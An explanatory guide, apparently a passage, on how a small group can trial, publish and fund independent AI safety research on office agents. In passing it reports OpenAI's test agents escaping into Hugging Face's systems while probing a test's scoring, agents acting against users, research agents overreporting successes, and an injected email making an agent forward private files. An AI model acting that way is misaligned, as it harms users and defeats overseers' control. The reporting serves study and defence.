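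Whatever the count, the four should not go ahead if the action would be illegal or would break a promise of confidentiality. They should also stop if someone describes a plausible way the project could cause serious, irreversible harm and nobody can show why that person is wrong or how to prevent the harm. If the danger is that criminals will copy the email, the four can publish a warning without the email's text and hold back the rest until the maker has fixed the fault.

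Other objections are not about harm. The objection that the host already does this is a reason to doubt the project's value. If the objection is that people will find the project odd, the group should ask which people and what would happen as a result. An adviser who has only a bad feeling should count as one vote against, because ending the project over any discomfort would give everyone a veto.

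The four shouldn't treat an adviser's silence as consent, because the adviser may be busy, or may know of a danger and be unable to discuss it. If two of the five advisers approve and three don't answer, the four should find other advisers before doing anything they can't reverse. They can reasonably tell allied groups "we will go ahead on Friday unless you object" about a public meeting, but not about the email.

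Other teams that could have acted but stayed silent may even have decided against it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, at first vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others had privately done the same. If the four other teams have studied the email and kept quiet, the group should take the drop from 86% to 19% seriously. If those teams have never seen it, their silence isn't evidence either way. To find out which is true, the group needs to ask them whether they know of this kind of fault and, if they do, why they haven't published it.

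## Testing the group's own plan

Under the check for harm, the four can run their tests in private, on their own accounts and with invented files, but they still don't know whether the tests are any good. No result could prove "We will make AI agents safer by testing them" wrong, so they need to break the plan into claims that could be proved false within a few months.

### From a theory of change to claims that can fail

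Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* calls it a common mistake to assume that impact will "magically happen afterward" once the research is complete. The group's plan doesn't explain how publishing the tests would lead anyone to act on them. They can fill this gap by writing out the steps and attaching a claim to each one. The chances and times below are invented.

| Step | Claim that can fail | Chance it holds | Time to test |
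|---|---|---|---|
| The tests find new faults | 600 tasks on two office agents turn up at least three breaches that the host's published tests miss | 50% | 8 weeks |
| Other people can rely on them | An outsider gets the same result from the written instructions alone | 80% | 4 weeks |
| Regulators use them | At least one of five public bodies names a decision, due within a year, that the result could change | 50% | 1 week |

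If the steps are independent, all three claims hold with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with whatever teaches the most per unit of time. Here that means asking the public bodies, which is as likely to end the plan as the search for faults and takes one week instead of eight. If the four ask the public bodies first, then follow the rest of the table in order and stop at the first failure, they will spend six weeks on average (1 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4). The engineers will want to look for faults first, since they already have a prototype, but going down the table in its original order would raise the average to 10.4 weeks (8 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 1).

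Steinhardt writes that he made little progress for over a year before he began working this way, and then finished a project every four months on average. He adds that other changes helped too. This is also only one researcher's account of himself. In a forum discussion of *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, a commenter says people need this advice because even clever people shy away, often without noticing, from the part of a project that could show they are doing the wrong thing. Miranda (2026) teaches students much the same method, which she calls "vectoring": finding the project's biggest uncertainty and reducing it first.

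A friendly conversation with an official is a poor test of the plan, because she can express interest without committing to anything. The four could instead spend a day writing a two-page mock report, clearly labelled as invented, and ask her what she would do differently after reading it. *Startup lessons for AI safety* warns against confusing adoption with impact, since people can cite research or pass a policy without reducing any risk. If the official would gladly read the report but still buy the same agent, that counts against the plan.

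### What four people can finish

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn suggests that two to five people work together for half a year on independent funding, to see whether they get on and can find a good research agenda. If it works, they can make the arrangement permanent, and otherwise they disband with "no hard feelings". They can begin by replicating or extending published work, and Hobbhahn thinks most senior researchers will suggest projects if asked nicely. He thinks administration hardly matters for six months. He also recommends fellowships such as MATS for a trial run.

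The four have savings for six months. Unless they find a small grant, they can't spend all of them on a trial, because they may need some to live on while they apply for jobs. The three tests in the table take thirteen weeks (52 person-weeks of work), which would use half their savings.

The plan is tractable only if the work fits into those weeks. Showing that breaches are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks per agent, or 30,000 for ten agents. If a person needs two minutes to check each task, the checking alone takes 1,000 hours, or about 25 person-weeks, which is nearly half of the trial.

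The 600 tasks in the table take just 20 hours to check, but they can reveal only common faults. If the agents commit a new kind of breach once in 100 tasks, the four have a 94% chance of seeing at least three cases. If it happens once in 1,000 tasks, the chance is 2%, and the trial will almost certainly fail even though the method works. The four should therefore decide before they start how common a fault has to be for a regulator to care about it.

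Model access is less of a problem for this plan because any customer can open an account for the products it involves. If the plan needed unreleased models, the group couldn't test its central claim alone and would do better to propose a joint trial to the host.

Starting with a replication also helps the group interpret a later failure. When a trial fails, it is hard to tell a bad idea from a good one carried out badly. In a replication the group knows what the answer should be, so it can test its own competence first. A failed replication may still be the paper's fault. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites one long effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without their authors' code. The four should therefore choose a result that somebody else has already reproduced, and spend no more than two of their eight weeks on it. If the replication succeeds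 but their own idea then finds no new faults, the idea is probably to blame.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose the plan has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 0, while joining the host is worth 30. If the four had to choose today, they should join, because their own plan is worth only 20 on average.

Now suppose that a trial costs 3 and its verdict is right four times in five, whether the plan is good or worthless.

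| | Plan is good | Plan is worthless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial passes | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| Trial fails | 4% | 64% | 68% |

After a pass, the plan is as likely to be good as worthless. It is then worth 50, so the four should pursue it. After a failure the chance that it is good drops to about 6%, and they should join. On average this is worth

0.32 × 50 + 0.68 × 30 = 36.4,

or 33.4 after the cost of the trial. The *value of information*, the improvement the four can expect in their decision because they learned something first, is 6.4 before that cost. Even a trial that was always right would be worth only 14, because a fifth of the time they would get 100 and otherwise 30, which averages 44.

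This assumes that the host will still take them after a failed trial. If it has filled the posts, the four are left with a plan worth 5.9 instead of a job worth 30. The trial fails 68% of the time, so a probability *q* of losing the offer lowers the trial's expected value by 0.68 × 24.1 × *q*, or 16.4*q*. That cancels the gain of 3.4 when *q* is about 21%. If they would go back to their old jobs instead, which counts as 0 here, the gain disappears at about 17%. So the four should ask the host whether it would hold the offer for thirteen weeks, and if the answer is vague they should shorten the trial or join.

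Trying first is also no better than joining at once if the trial's verdict is right only 71% of the time. An enthusiastic group is more likely to err by passing a bad plan than by failing a good one. Suppose the trial still passes 80% of good plans but also passes half of the worthless ones. A pass then raises the chance that the plan is good only to 29%. The plan is worth 29, still less than joining, so the four would do better to take the job even after a pass. They would have lost 3 by running a trial that could not change their decision.

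### Stop rules and outside review

To avoid this, the four should set the conditions for stopping before they see any results. The claims in the table become stop rules once each has a date: the end of week one for the public bodies, week nine for the faults and week thirteen for the outsider. They also need a rule about money, such as stopping if their savings fall below three months' expenses. They should send a dated copy of the rules to somebody who will ask about them.

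In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a strict version of this in an experiment with AI agents that invent ways of training safer models. Before each attempt, the agent writes a short paper on its method. The system freezes that text and publishes it with the score, so the agent can't rewrite its reasons afterwards. The four could do the same by writing two pages and emailing them to a friend before they start.

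Somebody outside the group should judge the results. The host knows the subject best but may want to hire the four, so the group also needs a likely user and a security researcher with no interest in the outcome. Conference reviewers are less reliable than they appear. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

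The host could provide a better test if it has found faults it hasn't yet published. It could give the four the names of six agents, three with a confirmed fault and three in which it has found none, without saying which are which. If the four find the faults, they have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. They also learn how often their method raises false alarms, though some of these may be real faults the host missed.

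Three things should worry the group during the trial.

**The goal changes after each result.** The four find no breaches of permission, so they decide to measure how politely agents refuse a request, and after that how quickly they work. The single trial had a 20% chance of passing a worthless plan. If they allow themselves three goals, each with that same chance, at least one will pass a worthless plan 49% of the time. Good plans will nearly always pass too, but the exercise is worth only 32.2 on average. Subtracting 3 for the trial leaves 29.2, which is less than joining at once, even with nothing subtracted for the extra attempts. Changing direction is sometimes right, since a failed test can reveal a better question. The four should then write a new claim, set a new date and make a further subtraction for the new trial.

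**Nobody outside the group uses the work.** Downloads and praise from friends don't count. By week thirteen someone should have asked for the next set of results or changed something because of the first. If the plan isn't aimed at officials, the users could be researchers who build on the work, or people who finish a course and find a job in the field.

If a larger team publishes the same thing first, that shows the group's idea was sound, but also that the world would have had it without them. The group should then ask what their version still adds. If it only adds a second confirmation, they can finish it in a fortnight and offer it to the larger team. If they expect to be beaten again, they have a good reason to join that team.

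### The objection from slow research

A thirteen-week limit suits tests of office software much better than mathematical work on what it means for a machine to have a goal. If everyone in a field had to produce quick results, very little of this mathematical work would get done. The economic model in *A Quest for Knowledge* gives this worry some support. In the model, researchers left to themselves choose questions too close to what people already know, and rewarding more distant discoveries makes them fail less often.

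Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) applies a related argument to AI. Some dangers are *legible*, meaning that company leaders and politicians can understand them. Others are obscure to them, and Dai thinks researchers and funders tend to overlook these too. Anyone who must impress an outsider within months will therefore pick a legible problem. Dai also argues that solving legible problems may do harm, because leaders will release a system once the faults they can see are fixed, even though the obscure ones remain. This would count against the four's whole plan, since leaders can easily see what is wrong with an agent that forwards confidential files.

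Critics commenting on the essay doubted that leaders wait even when they can see faults. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a scandal over its Grok chatbot. The same critic suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Dai's stronger claim depends entirely on how leaders behave, which neither side offered a way to measure. The weaker claim, that short deadlines favour problems that are easy to explain, is hard to dispute.

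A short trial can also be uninformative. Suppose a theoretical project has a 20% chance of success, and that after six months 30% of projects that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail have something to show. If this project has nothing to show by then, its chance of success falls only from 20% to 18%. If success would be worth 200, the project's expected value is still 36, more than the 30 from joining. Stopping would be a mistake, and a group that knew this in advance would have no reason to run the trial.

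A slow project can still make claims that might fail. In nine months, a group working on theory could try to show that its new definition handles a case that existing definitions get wrong, or prove its main result under simplified conditions. The judges should be specialists, including at least one who doubts the approach and can say beforehand what would impress her. The group should also name the people who would use the result next. *How theory can help AI safety* observes that people look for a direct link between a theory paper and what programmers at OpenAI type, which is very hard to find. The group can more easily state and check a link to other researchers, who would measure something different if the theory were right.

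Funding should follow the same timetable. People who know that their pay stops after six months will sensibly choose a question they can answer before then. A funder that wants them to explore can support them for two years and review the project along the way without putting their pay at risk. It can also divide its money among several projects. *Exploit or Explore?* estimates that a set of scientific labs would have produced substantially less, with fewer citations, if they had never explored unfamiliar ideas, but a lab with several projects can absorb a failure more easily than four people with one.

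None of this helps a group that calls its work slow only after missing a deadline. By his own account, Steinhardt went a year without much progress largely because he did things in the wrong order. The four can't excuse a delay by calling their work slow, because their plan promises a published test by next June.

### What AI research agents change

AI agents can now do much of the engineering in a trial cheaply. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI models 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked each to reproduce one main result per paper. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers when the code, data and trained model were available. The best rate was 27% without the trained model and 15% without code. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, and a confirmed success cost $66. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their price, so stronger agents may well do better.

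For about $120, the four could have an agent attempt ten replications. At the average rate across all the models, two would work, but the group would still have to find out which two. The agents reported 128 successes, while a separate AI auditor confirmed 73. One model reported 43 and the auditor confirmed only 10, though another model reported fewer than it had achieved. The most frequent error was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The $66 doesn't include the time a person has to spend on that checking.

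Agents can also search for solutions once somebody has decided how to score them. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. On all seven safety problems for which people had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Two of the three authors, Chen and Kirchner, are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on an Anthropic model. The study covers only problems that already have good public tests. The four are trying to build such a test, and Chen and colleagues leave that work to people.

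Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less tidy work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 in model fees and separate computing credits for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors firmly rejected both results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. The sample was only two papers, and the judges knew they were reading a machine's work. However, a second model made nearly all the same mistakes, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

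Faster engineering helps the four only if the verdict stays reliable. Suppose agents cut the cost of the trial from 3 to 1, but the group checks less carefully and the verdict is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. The value of trying first then falls from 33.4 to 31.6. If the four instead spend the saved time on checking, so that the cost stays at 3 but the verdict is right 90% of the time, the value rises to 37.2.

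AI progress also makes a trial's findings go out of date sooner. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best ones available at the time of testing. On a general index of capability, the models in the median paper trailed the best by 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag was growing. However, they had to estimate most of the testing dates, and the lag was only about a third as large among the 746 papers that gave one. The models are even older by the time a paper is published. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

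Some findings last longer than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) separates claims about what AI can do now, which expire, from historical measurements and explanations of how something works, which may not. For example, "In November 2026 this version of the agent broke its permissions in six of 600 tasks" will stay true, but "Office agents can't keep to their permissions" may be false by spring. An explanation of the six breaches, such as that the agent treats text in an email as an order from its user, could matter for years.

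The four should therefore put most of their effort into a method they can rerun quickly. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) found that each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter period of active scientific use, and concluded that specialising in any single model is a depreciating investment. Her data cover researchers, and office products may last longer. Still, the four can add a fourth claim to their table, that the finished method produces usable results within two days, without changes, on an agent released after they froze the method. If they have to rebuild the tests for every new product, the plan is much less tractable than it looked in week nine.

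Agents make engineering easier for other teams too, so one of them is more likely to publish first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, and Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Before the trial, the four could spend an evening asking several agents how they would test whether office software stays within its permissions. If the answers resemble the group's plan, other teams can get the same plan just as easily.

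## Building a public track record

After a successful trial, only the four friends and a few judges have seen the results, so a funder who has never met the group still can't assess its work. A *track record*, the published work and other results from which outsiders can judge a group, gives the funder something to read and lets strangers find mistakes the friends have missed.

A piece of work gives a funder better evidence of a group's ability if a weaker group would have struggled to produce it. Suppose that one unknown group in ten can do good research, and that 60% of these able groups but only 15% of the others could produce a replication that an outsider confirms. A group that has produced one has a 31% chance of being able to do good research. If 90% of able groups and 70% of the others could write a thoughtful forum essay, an essay raises the chance only from 10% to 12.5%. These figures,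 like the others in the example, are invented. AI tools now help almost anyone write a polished paper, so a paper that nobody has checked is becoming weaker evidence of ability.

### Value to the group and value to the world

A paper can be worth much more to the group that writes it than to the world. Say the four spend eight person-weeks on a paper that raises their chance of a grant from 20% to 40%. With the grant they would do work worth 30, while the applicant they displace would have done work worth 25. The paper is then worth 0.2 × 30, or 6, to the group, but the world gains only 0.2 × (30 − 25), or 1. If spending the same time on testing would have been worth 2, the four should have kept testing.

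The sum changes if a regulator uses the paper, or if the rival is bad. If the rival's work would have been worth 5, the paper adds 5 to the world just by helping the funder choose.

Useful work can also add little to a public track record. In an account of its security problems, METR (2026) describes a bug in its public website that could have exposed unpublished test data. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it privately. METR took the faulty service offline and paid a reward, but its account doesn't name the researcher. If the security researcher among the four does something similar, she should ask to be credited publicly.

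### Credibility before money

According to the April 2026 review of hiring, funders and incubators (programmes that help founders form a team, make a plan and find their first money) typically want a group to have credibility already. But people usually earn that credibility through research fellowships and research jobs, which are very selective and filter out most people who aren't researchers. In the example, the engineers might be accepted, but the former civil servant probably wouldn't be.

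The review's compiler offers this as an observation and reports finding no solid data on founders. The review does cite MATS's figure that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organisations. That fits the claim, but MATS picks unusually promising people, some of whom would have founded something anyway.

Public writing may be an alternative to the fellowships. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka favoured it as a way for founders to show their judgement. He thought the founders of the best organisations also wrote a lot, but conceded that even this wasn't a great predictor and that he didn't really know what was. Kidd replied that founders should try their ideas out on other people, but could do so without publishing research or forum posts. He thought founders of research organisations should often lead papers, though, and he welcomed posts presenting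 founders' pitches and theories of change for discussion.

The two men give the four nearly the same advice, which is to publish the research and post the plan. Another commenter raised the harder problem that nobody seems to know how to recognise good strategic judgement in writing. Dated predictions help a little because readers can check them, while an essay on the future of AI agents mostly shows how well its author writes. For example, the four could publish the prediction "By next June, at least two of these five public bodies will have bought an office agent without testing its permissions", and readers could check it a year later.

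### Credit inside a host, attention outside it

METR built its first track record inside another organisation, the Alignment Research Center, where it began as a team called ARC Evals. It became a separate non-profit in December 2023, after what METR calls an incubation period. A hosted team has colleagues who can review its drafts and readers who already know the host's name. The four's host has regulators among its readers, and a new group would need a long time to attract them.

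But outsiders may not be able to tell who did the work. The recommended citation for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists only METR as the author. On its list of publications, METR says that "a METR staff member" spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A funder reading the list can't tell who that was, though colleagues surely know.

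Some results also stay private. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* had reported only limited redactions, but for this assessment Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. A new employee at a host should expect similar restrictions, since even the best-known evaluator faces them.

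Before accepting jobs, the four should ask whose names go on reports, whether they may publish a method when its results are confidential, and whether a senior colleague could later confirm to a funder what they did. That confirmation may help them more than a publication, since the hiring managers MATS interviewed put more trust in the word of a colleague whose standards they knew.

If the four publish without a host organisation, nobody will doubt who wrote the report, but few people may read it. If one careful reader in a hundred sends a serious correction, a host's report with 500 careful readers will get about five. A report by the four with 40 careful readers has a 67% chance of getting none, and they could easily mistake the silence for approval. They will have to find critics themselves. The researchers whose result they replicated have a reason to read closely, and so does anyone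 who has publicly argued that such tests are useless. Paying a specialist to criticise the report for a day would also be worth the money.

### The outside investigation of August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had done it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July and added in an update on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research were working with it on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike was already helping OpenAI check what the models had done inside the two companies' networks.

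OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked for METR under contract. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. On 26 August they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They worked without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

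This was much less than METR thought a full investigation needed. On 28 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement, METR had published a proposal to let outsiders run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected such work to take weeks or months, but also saw a use for narrower investigations that establish basic facts sooner.

Even six days' work changed the public account. The Decoder had reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to noze's summary of the investigators' reconstruction, the agents were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because locking up the answers wouldn't remove that motive.

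METR had done work very close to what OpenAI needed. In 2025 it advised OpenAI on safety experiments with one of its models. In May 2026 it published a report on the risks from agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a lot of confidential information for the report, which documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. On 26 June METR also published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack two weeks later. Redwood brought its earlier work on AI control. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that a foundation gave Redwood $36.6 million for that and related work in November 2025.

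Personal connections, rather than their record, could also explain why OpenAI chose them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair objection to METR's independence, and it also suggests that published work may not be enough for a group with no friends at the company.

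OpenAI almost certainly couldn't have chosen an unknown group to investigate. It named its investigators eight days after its first statement, which left little time to find out whether strangers were competent. It also had to trust the investigators with confidential material. METR keeps its most sensitive data behind internal barriers, has had its security controls certified by an outside auditor and has hired a security lead. Even so, hackers targeted it in May, possibly to gain access to advanced models. A group of four that keeps its files in a shared online folder couldn't offer comparable protection.

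An unknown group still had work it could do. Hugging Face had traced roughly 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis of the attack, so by the end of August there were three accounts to compare. The four could have carefully listed where the accounts disagreed without needing any access. They could also have given released agents a test that was impossible to pass honestly and recorded what the agents did. METR took on Greenblatt from a different organisation for a single investigation, which is another way to get involved, although he was already well known in the field.

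People in government then listened to METR because of its record. On 30 September its president, Chris Painter, testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A new group with the same facts might have waited months for a reply from a senator's office.

### A first year

A small group can't build that kind of record in a year, but it can finish three modest pieces of work. The four could do all three at a host organisation, with its permission. Working independently, they would need new funding after six months, when their savings run out.

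The first is a replication, which the thirteen-week trial already includes. The four should publish their code and instructions, what the work cost, and every difference between their result and the original. They can call it finished when somebody outside the group has rerun it. An outside rerun also made the replication informative in the funder's calculation above.

By about the eighth month, somebody should have used one of the group's results. During the trial, the group asked public bodies to name a decision that its tests could change. It should pick one and deliver the results before that decision is due. A good outcome would be an official writing, "We switched off the agent's access to outside email because of this test." If she can't say so publicly, she may be willing to take a call from a funder. A result that confirms her existing choice can also count if a bad result would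 have led her to act differently.

The last piece is an account of something that went wrong, and METR's security report is a good model. In March 2026 a thief stole a key that METR used to run AI models and, over three weeks, spent about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR for free. A METR researcher had put an AI-written program online with a flaw that switched off its login check. METR says nobody noticed sooner because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit a usage limit, and the key had no spending cap. With these details, another group can check its own keys and dashboards for the same problems on the day it reads the report.

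METR published this in August, after making repairs and showing the draft to several AI companies, whose comments led to minor changes in wording. METR could also withstand the embarrassment, whereas a new group may worry that a funder will read only the first paragraph. The four could begin by publishing a failed idea instead of a security breach. For example, they could report that 600 tasks turned up only one fault the host had missed, and give their best explanation of why. Other teams would then know not to spend eight weeks on the same method.

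Building a track record takes time away from research. If four people work roughly 190 person-weeks a year between them and spend 30 of those writing, answering critics and preparing code, the record takes almost a sixth of their time. They can reduce this by skipping conference talks and commentary until the three pieces are done.

### How building a record goes wrong

A group that needs attention will be tempted to choose topics that attract it. After the attack on Hugging Face, almost any report on rogue agents could find readers, even if it only repeated what everyone already knew. Habryka expects the problem to grow with the field, because people who feel they deserve its money will work to get past whatever filters its funders use. Kidd answered that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants at MATS. The four can at least ask themselves whether they would still do a project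 if nobody could learn their names. The researcher who reported METR's bug did something useful under roughly those conditions.

Overclaiming is tempting for the same reason. Suppose the four find six breaches in 600 tasks. "AI agents can't be trusted with office files" would get far more attention than "two agents broke their permissions in 1% of our tasks", but only the second is true. With so few breaches, the real rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.2%, and if five of the six came from one agent, the result is weak evidence about the other. A new group with less evidence than METR has no good reason to sound more certain. METR had employee-level access at Anthropic, yet it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

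Wanting to show its work can also lead a group to publish what it should withhold. The check for harm covers deliberate publication, but accidents happen too, as with METR's bug, where some confidential data had got into a database meant only for less sensitive material. The four's transcripts contain the email that makes an agent forward private files, so publishing them in full would also publish the attack. They can instead publish the counts and a general description, and show the full text in confidence to someone who will vouch for it. If they worry about losing credit for finding the attack first, they can add some random characters to the file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Once the maker has fixed the fault, they can release the file, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that they had the email when they published the hash.

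## Finding money and what funders' decisions show

A track record gives a funder evidence to assess, but in 2023 the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had almost nobody to assess it. Its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, explained in a comment under *There should be more AI safety orgs* that she was the only person concentrating on grants for technical research and had no team. She had spent her first months on people who lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and much of her time since then on renewing existing grants and on proposals that advisers had passed to her. She had held off from an open call because she could not have kept up with the applications.

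Open Philanthropy also had a "different and higher bar" for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying them to study or change careers. Cotra wrote that new organisations often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced, and that no senior colleague had had time to work out a policy on new organisations. The four would have been the kind of applicant she found hardest to assess.

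### From a queue to a call for founders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

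In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invited founders to launch "ambitious AI safety initiatives". The announcement gives no amounts, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a funding platform that makes grants itself, lists three tiers: $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation, and $20 million to over $200 million to expand one. The offer quoted in *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has the same upper limits for the first two tiers and reserves larger sums for exceptional opportunities where the team has a strong track record. There is no deadline, though Coefficient may stop taking submissions if it receives too many. It filters out submissions that look AI-generated or are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

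In 2023 Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. Tailwind's lowest tier now covers that. It would also cover a year's work by the four, which would cost $300,000 if each took $5,000 a month and the group set aside $60,000 for computing and outside reviewers. Their subject may be a bigger obstacle than the amount they need. An office agent that forwards confidential files is a serious nuisance but hardly a catastrophe, so they would have to explain why their method would also catch an agent doing something much worse.

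The grants that Coefficient cites as signs of its new speed and ambition went to people quite unlike the four. It approved $10 million for an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. It also granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient particularly wants founders from the leading AI companies, and it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones". It has clearly lowered its bar for well-known people, but these examples don't show how far it has lowered it for strangers.

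### Where a small group can apply

Manifund profiles 13 main funders, whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, over half of it from Coefficient. Only six of the 13 take general applications, and their expected giving is about $142 million, or 8% of the total. These figures are rough because some are Manifund's guesses and money that one funder gives to another can be counted twice. The 8% also excludes Tailwind, although anyone can approach it. Still, most of the money goes to projects that funders find themselves. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, doesn't answer most proposals, and the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests.

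These are the main open routes that Manifund listed on 1 November 2026:

| Source | Size of grant | Application and stated decision time |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 15 minutes; five days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 over 6–12 months | 45 minutes; about four weeks |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Public proposal; sometimes a few days |
| Falcon Fund (on Manifund) | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week |
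| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | One to three pages and a CV; first response within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Six to eight weeks, recently longer |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies by round | Rolling; second round closes in mid-December |

BlueDot, the course provider, began giving grants on a large scale only in 2026. Its Rapid Grants are usually much smaller than the ceiling, as 1,181 of them totalled about $3.5 million, an average of about $3,000. A grant of that size wouldn't support the four for a week, but it would pay for model fees or for a specialist to critique their report. The largest Seed Grant would cover eight months of their budget, and BlueDot can also introduce recipients to bigger funders.

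On Manifund, applicants publish their proposals, and donors or "regrantors" (people with a budget to give away on their own judgement) choose among them. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. The four could describe their tests there in general terms but would have to leave out the email that makes an agent leak files.

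The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also offers a quick route to funding. About 40 people can each approve "speculation grants" from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A group that receives one is guaranteed a place in the fund's next main round.

Calls for proposals can offer larger sums for narrower subjects. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. It planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million and to give a final decision within eight weeks, but the call closed on 23 October. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's service for safety research on open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The credits would help the four only if they built a test agent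 on such a model. The AI company Mercor has set aside $5 million for safety research, but it pays the money to an institution in the US or UK, so the four would first need a legal entity or a sponsor.

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as charitable funders. A group that tests those companies' products should ask before applying whether the backers have any say in who gets the money.

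### Too few people to give the money away

A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. While at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that probably deserved money wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly.

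Finding founders makes the shortage of grantmakers worse. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff explain that it requires strategy work and headhunting, which take far more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking. They closed a call for proposals to free people for this work.

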